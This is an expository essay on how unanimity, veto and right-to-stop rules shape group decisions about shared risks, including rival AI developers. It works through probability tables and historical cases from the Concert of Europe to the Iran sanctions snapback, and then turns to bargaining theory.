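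### What happens if nobody decides

All these figures are for proposals to do something new. A group governing a risk often has to decide whether to stop something already under way, and then the same rule can have the opposite effect.

Suppose the five members review each other's projects. Each member recognises a dangerous project with probability 0.6, and wrongly objects to a safe one with probability 0.1. Again they judge independently. The results depend on how many objections it takes to stop a project:

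| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (right to stop) | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 68% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% |
| 5 (unanimity to stop) | 8% | 0.001% |

The first and last rows both give every member a veto. In the first, a project stops unless all five want it to continue, and in the last, it continues unless all five want it to stop. A government that says it will accept only unanimous decisions could mean either rule, and the difference matters a great deal.

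Five developers with no agreement may be in the last row. If any of them could build the same dangerous system, the world avoids it only if all five recognise the danger and hold back, which has a probability of 8%. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. They assume that everyone means well and that each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people who can each go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about half.

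They also note that the curse works in reverse. When any one member can block an action, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the group turns down too many good ideas. The 41% in the table is an example.

The best rule in the table depends on how much harm a dangerous project does. Suppose one project in ten is dangerous. Per hundred projects, a right to stop catches about 0.8 more dangerous ones than a rule requiring two objections, but it also stops about 30 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if a dangerous project does more than about 38 times as much harm as the loss of a safe one. If the ratio is between about 3 and 38, the group should require two objections, and if it is just below 3, the group should use a majority.

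A project that could kill large numbers of people would easily pass the test for a right to stop, while a product that might leak some customer data probably would not. The harm from a false alarm also varies. If the members can examine a project for two weeks and then let it resume, a mistaken halt delays it by two weeks, and a right to stop becomes much easier to justify.

A dishonest member also changes the figures. If one of the five objects to every project to hold back its rivals, and each member has a right to stop, every project is halted. A majority rule would still stop only about 5% of safe projects and 82% of dangerous ones. If one member instead never objects, perhaps because it profits from the projects, the other four would still halt 97% of dangerous projects if each had a right to stop. If stopping required all five to agree, the group would never halt any. A right to stop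 therefore protects well against careless members but poorly against obstructive ones, which are a serious worry among commercial rivals.

### Shared information and strategic votes

The percentages above hold only if members make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same test report and repeat its conclusion, they act as one reviewer and will stop 60% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones under every rule. If this happens for half of the projects and the members judge the rest independently, a right to stop halts about 79% of dangerous projects instead of 99%. Adding reviewers therefore helps mainly if they run their own tests.

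Unanimous agreement can be a warning sign. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts whose judges may be under somebody's control, where a unanimous verdict may reflect that control rather than the evidence. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. A group reviewing AI projects need not go that far, but when all five of its reviewers find a risky project safe, it should at least check whether they used the same evidence.

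Members may also vote against their own evidence. Suppose any one of five members can stop a project, and one member thinks it has spotted a danger. If one project in ten is dangerous, that member's evidence alone puts the chance of danger at 40%. But its objection changes the result only if the other four have not objected. If those four vote honestly and saw nothing, the chance falls to about 2.5%, so the member may reasonably decide to keep quiet. If every member reasons this way, though, the others' silence is no longer evidence of safety, and a dangerous project can go ahead even though several members noticed the danger.

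*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that need a unanimous vote to convict, which lets any juror block a conviction. In the model, strategic jurors may convict many innocent defendants and acquit many guilty ones, and a larger jury may convict the innocent more often.

The evidence for this is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports on groups of three and six in a laboratory version of the problem. Under unanimity, many participants did vote for the equivalent of conviction against their own information. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory.

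The theory also depends on jurors not talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model, and finds general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

Discussion can make the choice of rule matter less. If the five reviewers all consider a dangerous project 20 times as bad as losing a safe one, they should stop any project that at least two of them find dangerous. Once they have shared their findings, they will all want the same decision, so any voting rule will produce it. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. They found that when participants could talk first, the differences between the rules shrank considerably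 and the decisions improved.

*Deliberative Voting* reaches a similar theoretical result for all the rules short of unanimity. After discussion, members can all vote the same way, and then no single vote changes the outcome, so nobody gains by voting differently. This doesn't hold under unanimity, where one vote can always block.

Goeree and Yariv included groups with conflicting interests, so their result does not depend on everyone wanting the same thing. But their participants had no trade secrets and no competition lawyers advising them on what they could tell each other. Bostrom and colleagues add that the relevant information may itself be dangerous to share and that well-informed people often still disagree. The formal rule probably matters more for rival developers and rival states than it did in the laboratory.

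### Ways to soften a veto

Powerful members often refuse to join without a veto. Several devices let them keep one but make it harder to use, or less damaging to the others when they use it.

The simplest option is *abstention*. A member that dislikes a proposal but can live with it declines to vote, and the group goes ahead. The permanent members of the UN Security Council do this regularly. Under the European Union's common foreign policy, a government can abstain and declare that it will not apply the decision, although it accepts that the decision commits the Union. If too many governments abstain in this way, the decision fails.

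A group can also let members distinguish between voting no and vetoing. Under a *majority rule with veto power*, a proposal passes if most members support it and nobody vetoes it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, show that in their model such rules are better for everyone than the usual forms of unanimity. A member can report its doubts by voting no and save the veto for proposals that would really hurt it. Suppose the five members who each approve with probability 0.9 would each veto with probability 0.02 and vote an ordinary no with probability 0.08. About 90% of proposals would then pass, instead of 59% under unanimity.

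Under a *silence procedure*, the chair circulates a draft, which takes effect unless somebody objects by a deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted decisions this way in 2020, when the pandemic kept it from meeting normally, and gave members at least 72 hours to object. A member that wants to block a draft has to object openly and in time. Silence procedures work well for routine matters, but a small delegation may miss the deadline on an important one.

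*Consensus minus one* lets a group act without the consent of the member whose conduct is at issue. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the forerunner of the OSCE, adopted this rule in 1992 for states that grossly violated their commitments, and used it against Yugoslavia the same year. The rule is narrower than a four-of-five rule, under which the group could override any one member on any subject. The group still cannot act if one other member objects on the offender's behalf.

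*Reverse consensus* makes a decision take effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. In the World Trade Organization, the ruling stands unless all members oppose it, including the country that won. But the organisation still appoints its appeal judges by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear cases. A losing country can now leave a dispute unresolved by appealing. A group that adopts reverse consensus for its rulings should therefore check who can block the appointment of the people who make them.

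An *opt-out* lets the majority go ahead while a dissenting member stays outside the decision. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a limit does not bind a country that objects in time. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. Opt-outs do little harm where each member mainly affects itself. When the risk is shared, one member's opt-out can leave everyone exposed, especially if that member is the most careless. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, parties cannot opt out of tighter limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. These limits bind every party once they are approved by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing ones.

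An *expiry date* changes the default after a fixed time. If permission for a risky project runs out after six months and needs unanimous renewal, a member that wants to continue has to persuade the others. If a restriction runs out, the advantage goes to those who dislike it. The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia, for example, have needed unanimous renewal every six months, which has given each government a regular opportunity to threaten to end them. (The Iran nuclear deal combined a veto with a reversed default, and the next section covers it.)

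These devices can be combined. Five developers might give each member the right to pause a project for 30 days, and require two votes to extend the pause. A member that saw a danger could then act at once without persuading anyone, but a member that only wanted to delay a rival would need another member's vote to continue the pause beyond 30 days. The developers would also have to limit how often one member could pause the same project, because otherwise that member could start a new pause whenever the last one expired.

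The following table matches the main rules to decisions that a group governing a shared risk is likely to face.

| Rule | Decisions it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member decides | Minor matters, and urgent steps that are easy to reverse | The others bear the cost of a mistake |
| Simple majority | Frequent decisions where acting wrongly and failing to act cost about the same | The same minority may lose every time |
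| Qualified majority | Updating technical standards under terms that everyone has already accepted | A small bloc can prevent changes |
| Weighted votes | Budgets and shared facilities to which members contribute unequally | Influence may not match the share of votes |
| Consensus | Plans that need everyone's cooperation but not everyone's enthusiasm | Silence can hide a member's reluctance |
| Unanimity | Founding terms and new duties that members would not accept from a majority | A bad default can last indefinitely |
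| Right to stop | Halting projects that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm | One member can obstruct its rivals |
| Two objections to stop | Halting projects whose harm would be serious but recoverable | The group misses a danger that only one member sees |

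## How unanimity has worked among a few powers

Great powers have usually insisted on unanimity among themselves, whatever rules they accepted for smaller states. How well it worked seems to have depended a good deal on the default. In occupied Germany, for example, each victor kept control of its own zone if the four could not agree, so none of them needed an agreement very badly. The defaults in other well-known cases were quite different:

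| Case | Who could block | What happened without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Concert of Europe, from 1815 | Nobody formally, but any great power could refuse to take part | Each power acted alone or with whoever agreed |
| Allied Control Council, 1945–48 | Each of four military commanders | Each commander ran his own zone |
| UN Security Council and the Baruch Plan, 1945–48 | Each of five permanent members | The Council did nothing, and countries were free to build atomic bombs |
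| Antarctic marine commission, 2016 | Any of 25 members | Fishing continued under the existing rules, and temporary rules expired |
| Sanctions on Iran, 2015–25 | Any permanent member could block continued relief | UN sanctions returned |

### The Concert of Europe

Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia signed an alliance against renewed French aggression on 20 November 1815, five months after Waterloo. Article 6 provided for further meetings to keep the peace, but the encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* calls this provision "little more than a pious exhortation". The powers had no secretariat or voting rule, and they met only when they chose to. France joined them in 1818.

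A power that disagreed could stay out, but it could not legally stop the others. In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to act against revolutions in other countries. Britain rejected the claim, but Austria still sent an army to crush the revolution in Naples the following year. France invaded Spain in 1823 despite British objections. Britain had something like a veto only where its navy could block the others, which is probably one reason no other European power sent an army to help Spain recover its American colonies.

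The best-known joint decision concerned Belgium, which revolted against its Dutch king in 1830. The five powers met in London, recognised Belgium as independent and agreed that it should be permanently neutral. France gave up the most. Its king declined the crown that the Belgian congress had offered to his son, and France withdrew the troops it had sent into Belgium in 1831 to repel a Dutch invasion. The neutrality lasted until Germany invaded in 1914.

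The most influential account of why the Concert held is *Security regimes*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1982). He argued that the powers restrained themselves because each expected the others to do the same, and that they took a broader and longer view of their interests than usual. He thought this required the great powers to prefer a regulated order to a free-for-all, and each to believe that the others did too. None could see expansion as the best route to safety, and all had to see war as very costly. Most European governments had learned how costly war was from more than twenty years of fighting France. Jervis considered such cooperation harder to establish than economic cooperation, partly because a state that trusts the wrong rival may not get a second chance.

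Other scholars doubt that the Concert restrained anyone. Korina Kagan argued in 1997 that the powers' behaviour towards the declining Ottoman Empire was ordinary competition. Branislav Slantchev argued in 2005 that the territorial settlement of 1815 gave enough states a reason to defend it, so they needed no special habits of restraint. The political scientist Dan Lindley counts over a dozen proposals for modern institutions modelled on the Concert, although scholars still disagree about whether it promoted peace at all.

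The Belgian case is inconclusive, because France may have backed down under threat. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, had said that the French troops must leave or there would be a general war. Tsar Alexander I's behaviour in the early 1820s is better evidence for Jervis. When the Greeks rebelled against the Ottomans, many Russians wanted to fight for them, but Alexander held back, largely because the other powers asked him to. His successor, however, went to war with the Ottomans in 1828.

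The Concert weakened as the generation that had fought Napoleon left office. Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854, and many historians date the Concert's end to that war, although the powers continued to hold joint conferences for decades. The rules had not changed, but the Concert relied entirely on each member believing that the others would hold back, and the members had stopped believing this.

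### The Allied Control Council for Germany

The four powers that occupied Germany after the Second World War put their unanimity rule in writing. Their declaration of 5 June 1945, which appears in German History in Documents and Images as *Statement by the Governments of the United Kingdom, the United States* (1945), gave supreme authority to the American, British, French and Soviet commanders. Each would exercise it alone in his own zone, and the four would exercise it jointly "in matters affecting Germany as a whole". They formed the Control Council to decide these joint matters, and its decisions had to be unanimous.

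A commander who vetoed a proposal for all of Germany could therefore still do what he wanted in his own part of it. The Council agreed on quite a lot in its first two years, including the repeal of Nazi laws, rules for removing Nazis from public office and the formal abolition of Prussia. But Time's *Vkhod Vospreshchyon* (Russian for "entry forbidden") made fun of the commanders for agreeing on sugar taxes and congratulating each other on promotions while they remained divided on what mattered.

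The first serious obstruction came from France. At Potsdam in August 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders had agreed to treat Germany as one economy and to set up central German departments for finance, transport, communications, foreign trade and industry. They had not invited France, but it had an equal vote in the body that was supposed to carry out the agreement. The French government wanted to separate the Rhineland and the Ruhr from Germany and feared that central departments would make this impossible, so its representative blocked them in the autumn of 1945.

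A rule requiring three votes out of four would have let the others create the departments over French objections. It would also have let the three western powers outvote the Soviet Union whenever they disagreed with it, and Stalin was very unlikely to agree to that. Once the Cold War began, the unanimity rule was the Soviet Union's main reason to stay in the Council.

In the meantime each occupier governed its own zone. The Americans and British merged theirs economically in January 1947. In early 1948 they met in London with France and the Benelux countries, but without the Soviet Union, to plan a West German government. Sokolovsky (1948), in *Statement by Marshal Sokolovsky Marking the Soviet Withdrawal*, complained that the western powers were deciding questions that belonged to the Council and refusing to tell it what they had decided. Under the 1945 terms, the Soviet commander was largely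 right. The western governments could reply that the Council had failed to settle these questions in almost three years, and that Germans could not wait indefinitely for a working economy.

The Allied Control Council broke down on 20 March 1948. In a secret telegram, *United States Political Adviser for Germany (Murphy) to the Secretary of State*, Murphy (1948) reported that the Soviet chairman, Sokolovsky, had asked for the meeting after the Council's deputies found no regular business to put on its agenda. The western members refused to discuss a declaration on Germany by Czechoslovakia, Poland and Yugoslavia, which they regarded as propaganda. Sokolovsky announced that the Council no longer existed as an organ of government and walked out. According to *Time*, he had brought his parting statement already typed.

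The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June, and two German states followed in 1949. The Council's unanimous decision in November 1945 to approve three air corridors between Berlin and the western zones still proved very useful. The Soviets closed the roads and railways, which no equally clear written agreement covered, but the western powers flew supplies along the corridors for almost a year. Air controllers from all four countries continued to work together in Berlin until 1990. If they had stopped, aircraft from both sides might have collided, so no country had much to gain by leaving.

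### The Security Council veto

In February 1945, a few months before the Control Council began its work, Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin agreed at Yalta on how the future United Nations Security Council would vote. Any seven of its eleven members could decide a procedural question, such as whether to discuss a dispute. All other decisions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members (Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States). A permanent member that was a party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council voted on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it could still veto sanctions or force against itself.

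This was already a compromise. The Soviet Union had wanted permanent members to keep their veto even in disputes they were involved in. It raised the subject again at the San Francisco conference that spring, arguing that a single permanent member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. Stalin gave way in June after an American envoy visited him in Moscow.

The smaller countries at San Francisco disliked the veto, and Australia led an attempt to remove it from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Its amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers had made clear that they would not join without the veto, so rejecting it would have meant no organisation at all. Many governments remembered that the US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. The best argument for the veto is still that a Security Council able to order military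 action against a great power might start the kind of war it exists to prevent. But the veto also means that the Council cannot act against the five countries able to do the most harm.

States keep their right of self-defence when a veto blocks the Council, and they have also found other ways to act. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, so the other members could recommend military help for South Korea. After the Soviet delegate returned and began blocking further steps, the General Assembly decided that it could recommend collective action itself whenever a veto prevented the Council from acting. The Assembly's recommendations are not binding, however.

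### The Baruch Plan

Within a year of the San Francisco conference, the United States proposed a large exception to the veto. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that no permanent member could use its veto to protect a country from punishment for breaking rules on atomic energy. In the speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, beginning with uranium, and inspect the rest. The plan would proceed in stages, each building confidence for the next, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked.

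The Soviet Union had strong reasons to refuse. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs and had dropped two of them on cities the year before. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the Americans still had their weapons. The inspectors would have learned the location of Soviet mines and factories, which the United States could have used to choose bombing targets. If the United States then decided that the controls were inadequate, it could keep its bombs even though the Soviet Union had already irreversibly disclosed this information.

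The voting rule made this worse. The authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States controlled the majority (Nuremberg.Media, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021). That majority might have accused the Soviet Union of a violation, rightly or wrongly, and voted for sanctions or war, and Moscow would have had no legal way to stop it. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said the plan violated the UN Charter (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). He could fairly say that his country had joined the United Nations on the understanding that it would have a veto. The United States had joined on the same understanding. It is hard to imagine the US Senate approving the same plan if the Soviet Union had held the only bombs and could count on ten votes out of twelve.

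The commission's vote on 30 December 1946 gave some support to Gromyko's point. Ten members approved the report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives this veto as the reason the plan failed.

Baruch argued that a ban without punishment would be worthless, and that a veto would let the countries most capable of building bombs escape punishment. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had led the work on an earlier American plan and thought removing the veto was a mistake. If a great power started building bombs in secret, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a United Nations vote would not make that war any smaller. Acheson seems to have been right, because removing the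 veto would have added little to what the others could do to a violator, and the proposal gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to reject the plan.

The United States and the Soviet Union were closer to agreement on inspection than on punishment. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors. But the two sides still disagreed about whether disarmament or inspection should come first. A telegram from the US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), noted that Gromyko had proposed in June to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The United States would then have given up its bombs before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *international control*, adds that the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb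 to offset Soviet troops in Europe.

Dropping the veto provision might not have saved the plan. Stalin already had a crash programme to build his own bomb. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Soviet documents from the time, which suggest that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Formal debate continued into 1948, but OSTI considers the plan dead by early 1947. The default was that both countries went on building bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Each government evidently preferred this to the other's terms. (Some proposals for controlling AI follow the Baruch Plan, and a later section discusses them.)

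### The Ross Sea reserve

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) decides by consensus. In 2016 it had 24 member states plus the European Union, making it much larger than the other groups. By the end of the talks on a reserve in the Ross Sea, though, the difficulty was mainly with two members, China and Russia. Without a decision, the existing fishing rules stayed in force, which suited countries that wanted to fish there.

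New Zealand and the United States promoted the Antarctic reserve. Negotiations over it were intense and lasted five years, according to Cassandra Brooks of the University of Colorado Boulder and her colleagues. China prevented any progress in 2014. A year later it endorsed a revised plan, leaving only Russia blocking the reserve, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations Miss Historic Opportunity to Protect Antarctic Waters* (2015). The revised plan covered 1.57 million square kilometres, 20% more than the version under consideration when that year's meeting began.

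China dropped its opposition to the reserve after the promoters added a zone for research fishing of krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat. Russia wanted the reserve to have an end date. Dialogue Earth quotes Claire Christian, who directs a coalition of conservation groups, on both concessions. Russia refused the promoters' offer of 50 years, according to a Guardian report that the Blue Marine Foundation reproduces, and the two sides settled on 35.

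The commission adopted the reserve in October 2016, and it took effect on 1 December 2017. It covers 1.55 million square kilometres, 72% of which is closed to all fishing, according to MPAtlas. Wilson Center's *A Pyrrhic Victory in Antarctica?* suggests that Russia agreed partly because it wanted better relations with the United States and a chance to look cooperative. The same article considers the final terms a win for countries that hope to exploit the region's resources. That seems too harsh for a reserve that closed 1.12 million square kilometres to fishing, but the 2052 end date is a weakness. Keeping the reserve after that will require another consensus, so any one member will be able to end it by refusing.

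CCAMLR has since experienced some of this with krill. Since 1991 it has limited the catch in the Atlantic part of the Southern Ocean to 620,000 tonnes a year, and a temporary measure from 2009 spread this catch over several areas so that ships would not take all of it from one feeding ground. In 2024 China and Russia blocked the renewal of the temporary measure, and it lapsed (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*). The following year the fleets reached the limit so quickly that the season had to end early for the first time. A conservation group's account attributes the early closure to the lapse (*CCAMLR Talks End Without Consensus on Krill Fishing*, Marine Technology News, 2025).

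The commission has not created another reserve since 2016. At its meeting in October 2026, China and Russia again blocked a proposal by Argentina and Chile to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, where krill fishing is concentrated. UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, which relays reporting by Mongabay, adds that China proposed its own reserve in another area. China also wanted to limit the size and duration of future reserves and allow fishing in them.

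According to the Russian news site NewsInfo.Ru, Russia's fisheries researchers argue that conservation is often a pretext for closing potential fishing grounds, and that the science behind the proposed krill restrictions is weak. This objection doesn't fully explain Russia's position, since Russia also helped block the renewal of a measure that had applied for fifteen years. But a reserve burdens a country that fishes more than one that doesn't, so a fishing country will naturally ask for better evidence.

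Consensus has also protected the krill. In 2026 Norway, which has one of the two largest fleets in the fishery, proposed raising the catch limits, but others blocked the proposal. Unlike the 2009 measure, the 620,000-tonne limit has no fixed expiry date, so this deadlock left it in place.

The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* (2026) quotes campaigners who think the Argentine and Chilean proposal is now much closer to success. Many members have agreed to continue talks on it between meetings. Ten years of failure outside the Ross Sea suggest that the 2016 concessions did not establish a formula that works everywhere. Another reserve may still be possible, since the Ross Sea reserve itself took five years.

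### The Iran snapback

In July 2015, Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The western governments worried that Iran would break the limits after the Security Council lifted its sanctions, and that Russia or China would then veto reimposing them. The Council dealt with this through a mechanism diplomats call the *snapback*.

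The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) sets out the procedure. Any participating state could notify the Council that it believed another participant had significantly failed to keep its commitments under the deal. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution *continuing* the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution did not pass, the sanctions from six earlier resolutions came back automatically. The complaining state could stop the process by reporting that the parties had resolved the problem.

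By 2015 the Council had fifteen members, and a resolution needed nine votes and no veto. To impose sanctions again in the ordinary way, the western powers would have needed nine votes and the acquiescence of both Russia and China. Under the snapback, Iran's friends needed nine votes and the acquiescence of Britain, France and the United States. As Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains, a permanent member still in the deal could restore the sanctions by proposing continued relief and then vetoing it. (Germany could start the process, but it had no veto.)

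Unless somebody restored the sanctions first, the whole resolution, including the snapback, would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took formal effect.

The device protected the western governments better than it protected Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which needed no UN vote. Iran's main remedy was to stop complying too, and from 2019 it exceeded the agreed limits. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback. It argued in a letter to the Council, circulated by the United Nations (2020), that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed and the Council's presidents took no action, which showed that a party's right to act alone depended on whether others accepted that it still had that right.

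On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause expired, France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice themselves. They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. On 9 September, Iran signed an agreement with the agency in Cairo covering all its nuclear facilities, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed in June. The agreement suggests that the threat had some effect, but the Europeans judged that Iran had still not met their conditions.

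On 19 September, four Council members voted to continue sanctions relief for Iran, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed without any veto. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because sanctions would return unless the Council voted to continue relief, whereas Russia or China would have vetoed an ordinary resolution to restore them.

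A week later Russia and China proposed extending the 2015 resolution by six months and lost by the same margin. The Russian delegate then said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports. The sanctions returned on 27 September under the terms of the resolution, and the United Nations restored its sanctions list.

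Russia and China argue that the Europeans broke the deal themselves and so lost the right to enforce it. A letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated that summer also argued that a complaining state first had to exhaust the deal's own procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020. The Europeans' position looks stronger on the wording alone, because the resolution only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure, and the 30 days begin when a participant gives notice of what it *believes* to be a significant breach. But Iran understandably objects to sanctions for breaking a deal that the United States had abandoned first.

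The dispute has made the sanctions much harder to enforce. A committee of all the Council's members is supposed to oversee them, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. In September 2026 the committee still had no chair, and China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates for the panel, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed the extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. The 2015 drafters had reversed the default for the sanctions, but the monitoring bodies still depended on ordinary agreement. The World Trade Organization's appeals body failed in much the same way.

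Western governments may monitor the sanctions on Iran outside the Security Council. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions the possibility of a separate monitoring team including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A similar team replaced the UN experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence, but it could not make Russia or China act on it.

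The sanctions have not reopened Iran's main nuclear sites to inspectors either. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after the military attacks began. In October 2026 its director general told the Council that Iran had still not let the agency verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. Iran's war with the United States and Israel makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to the snapback. Iran maintains that nothing remains to enforce. It wrote to the Secretary-General on 2 December that Resolution 2231 and everything under it had expired in October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

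### What five chosen cases can and cannot show

We cannot estimate from these cases how often unanimity succeeds. People remember them because something dramatic happened, while few have heard of the air controllers who cooperated in Berlin throughout the Cold War. We also have no comparable cases in which the same powers faced the same problems under majority rule. With a different voting rule, the Control Council might still have broken up in 1948, or it might never have met.

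The cases are also not independent. Britain, France and Russia took part in all five, and Moscow was an important objector in the four since 1945. Any apparent general pattern in how vetoes work may therefore partly reflect Russian foreign policy.

A single case is hard to learn from if scholars build their theory on it. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, points out that Jervis based his definition of a concert on the nineteenth-century one, including the condition that a concert follows only a major war against a would-be dominant power. If that condition is correct, states cannot create a concert to prevent such a war in the first place. But the condition may only reflect the circumstances of 1815.

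A few cases can still disprove general claims. The Ross Sea reserve shows that a consensus body can adopt a large restriction that two powerful members opposed for years. France's conduct in 1945 contradicts the idea that only rivals obstruct. The Iranian sanctions show that even when a party wins under a reversed veto, the result may still not be carried out.

The conclusion that the default matters is more tentative. In Germany, in the atomic negotiations and over krill, the members that refused to agree could accept what followed. However, the main evidence that they could accept it is that they refused, so the explanation is partly circular. A fairer test would record before a negotiation how each member would fare without a deal, then check afterwards whether the members that blocked the deal were those with the least to lose.

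## Reaching a compromise between unequal parties

Two parties can both want an agreement and still fail to reach one because they disagree about its terms. Suppose states A and B would have 100 to divide if they cooperated. If the talks failed, A would get 40 and B would get 10, amounts called their *fallbacks*. Any division that gives A more than 40 and B more than 10 is better for both than no deal. A might therefore ask for 85 and B for 55, and each could point out that the other would gain by accepting.

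### What each party would get without a deal

The American mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to this problem in 1950. If A's share is $x$, A gains $x - 40$ from the deal and B gains $(100 - x) - 10$. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

$$\max_x \; (x - 40)(90 - x).$$

The product is largest at $x = 65$, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. In this example, the solution splits the 50 that cooperation adds equally, giving each side 25 more than its fallback. Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The parties leave no gains unclaimed, and parties in identical positions get the same amount. The result doesn't change if one party measures its gains on a different scale, or if an option that nobody would have chosen disappears.

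If B raises its fallback from 10 to 30, cooperation adds only 30, and the split becomes 55 to 45. B gets 10 more because of an alternative it never uses. A could instead try to worsen B's fallback, and reducing it from 10 to 0 would raise A's share to 70. Both sides may therefore put considerable resources into improving their positions before they agree to anything. Blame also doesn't affect the split in Nash's solution, so a party that would do well without an agreement gets a larger share even if it created most of the risk.

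Nash assumed that the parties know each other's fallbacks, but real negotiators often don't. B can claim that its fallback is 30 when it is really 10, and may have to refuse several reasonable offers to make the claim believable. A party that delays or refuses consent to get better terms is a *hold-out*. If A also exaggerates and says it could get 75 on its own, the two claims add up to 105, and they can't agree on any division unless at least one of them admits it was bluffing.

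### Why a long future can delay agreement

Many scholars of international relations had argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. The political scientist Fearon (1998) agreed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that this makes promises easier to enforce. But he pointed out that states must first settle on the terms, and they bargain harder when they may have to live with those terms for decades.

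In Fearon's model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. They do not cooperate until one gives in. In his numerical example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and both states value a benefit about 10% less for each year of waiting. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they reach agreement within a year 63% of the time. If they value a benefit only 5% less for each year of waiting, Fearon's formula gives a 39% chance of agreement within a year.

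In the same model, unequal deals can be harder to enforce. Suppose two states share 100 a year. A state that cheats gets 150 a year until the other notices, and then the deal collapses and both lose 50 a year. At a 10% discount rate, a state that gets half will keep its word if the other would catch it cheating within about seven years. For a state that gets only 20, the limit is about four years. But if that state is weak and would lose 100 a year after a collapse, its limit rises to about six and a half years. An unequal deal can therefore last while the state with the smaller share has a poor alternative, but may break down once that alternative improves.

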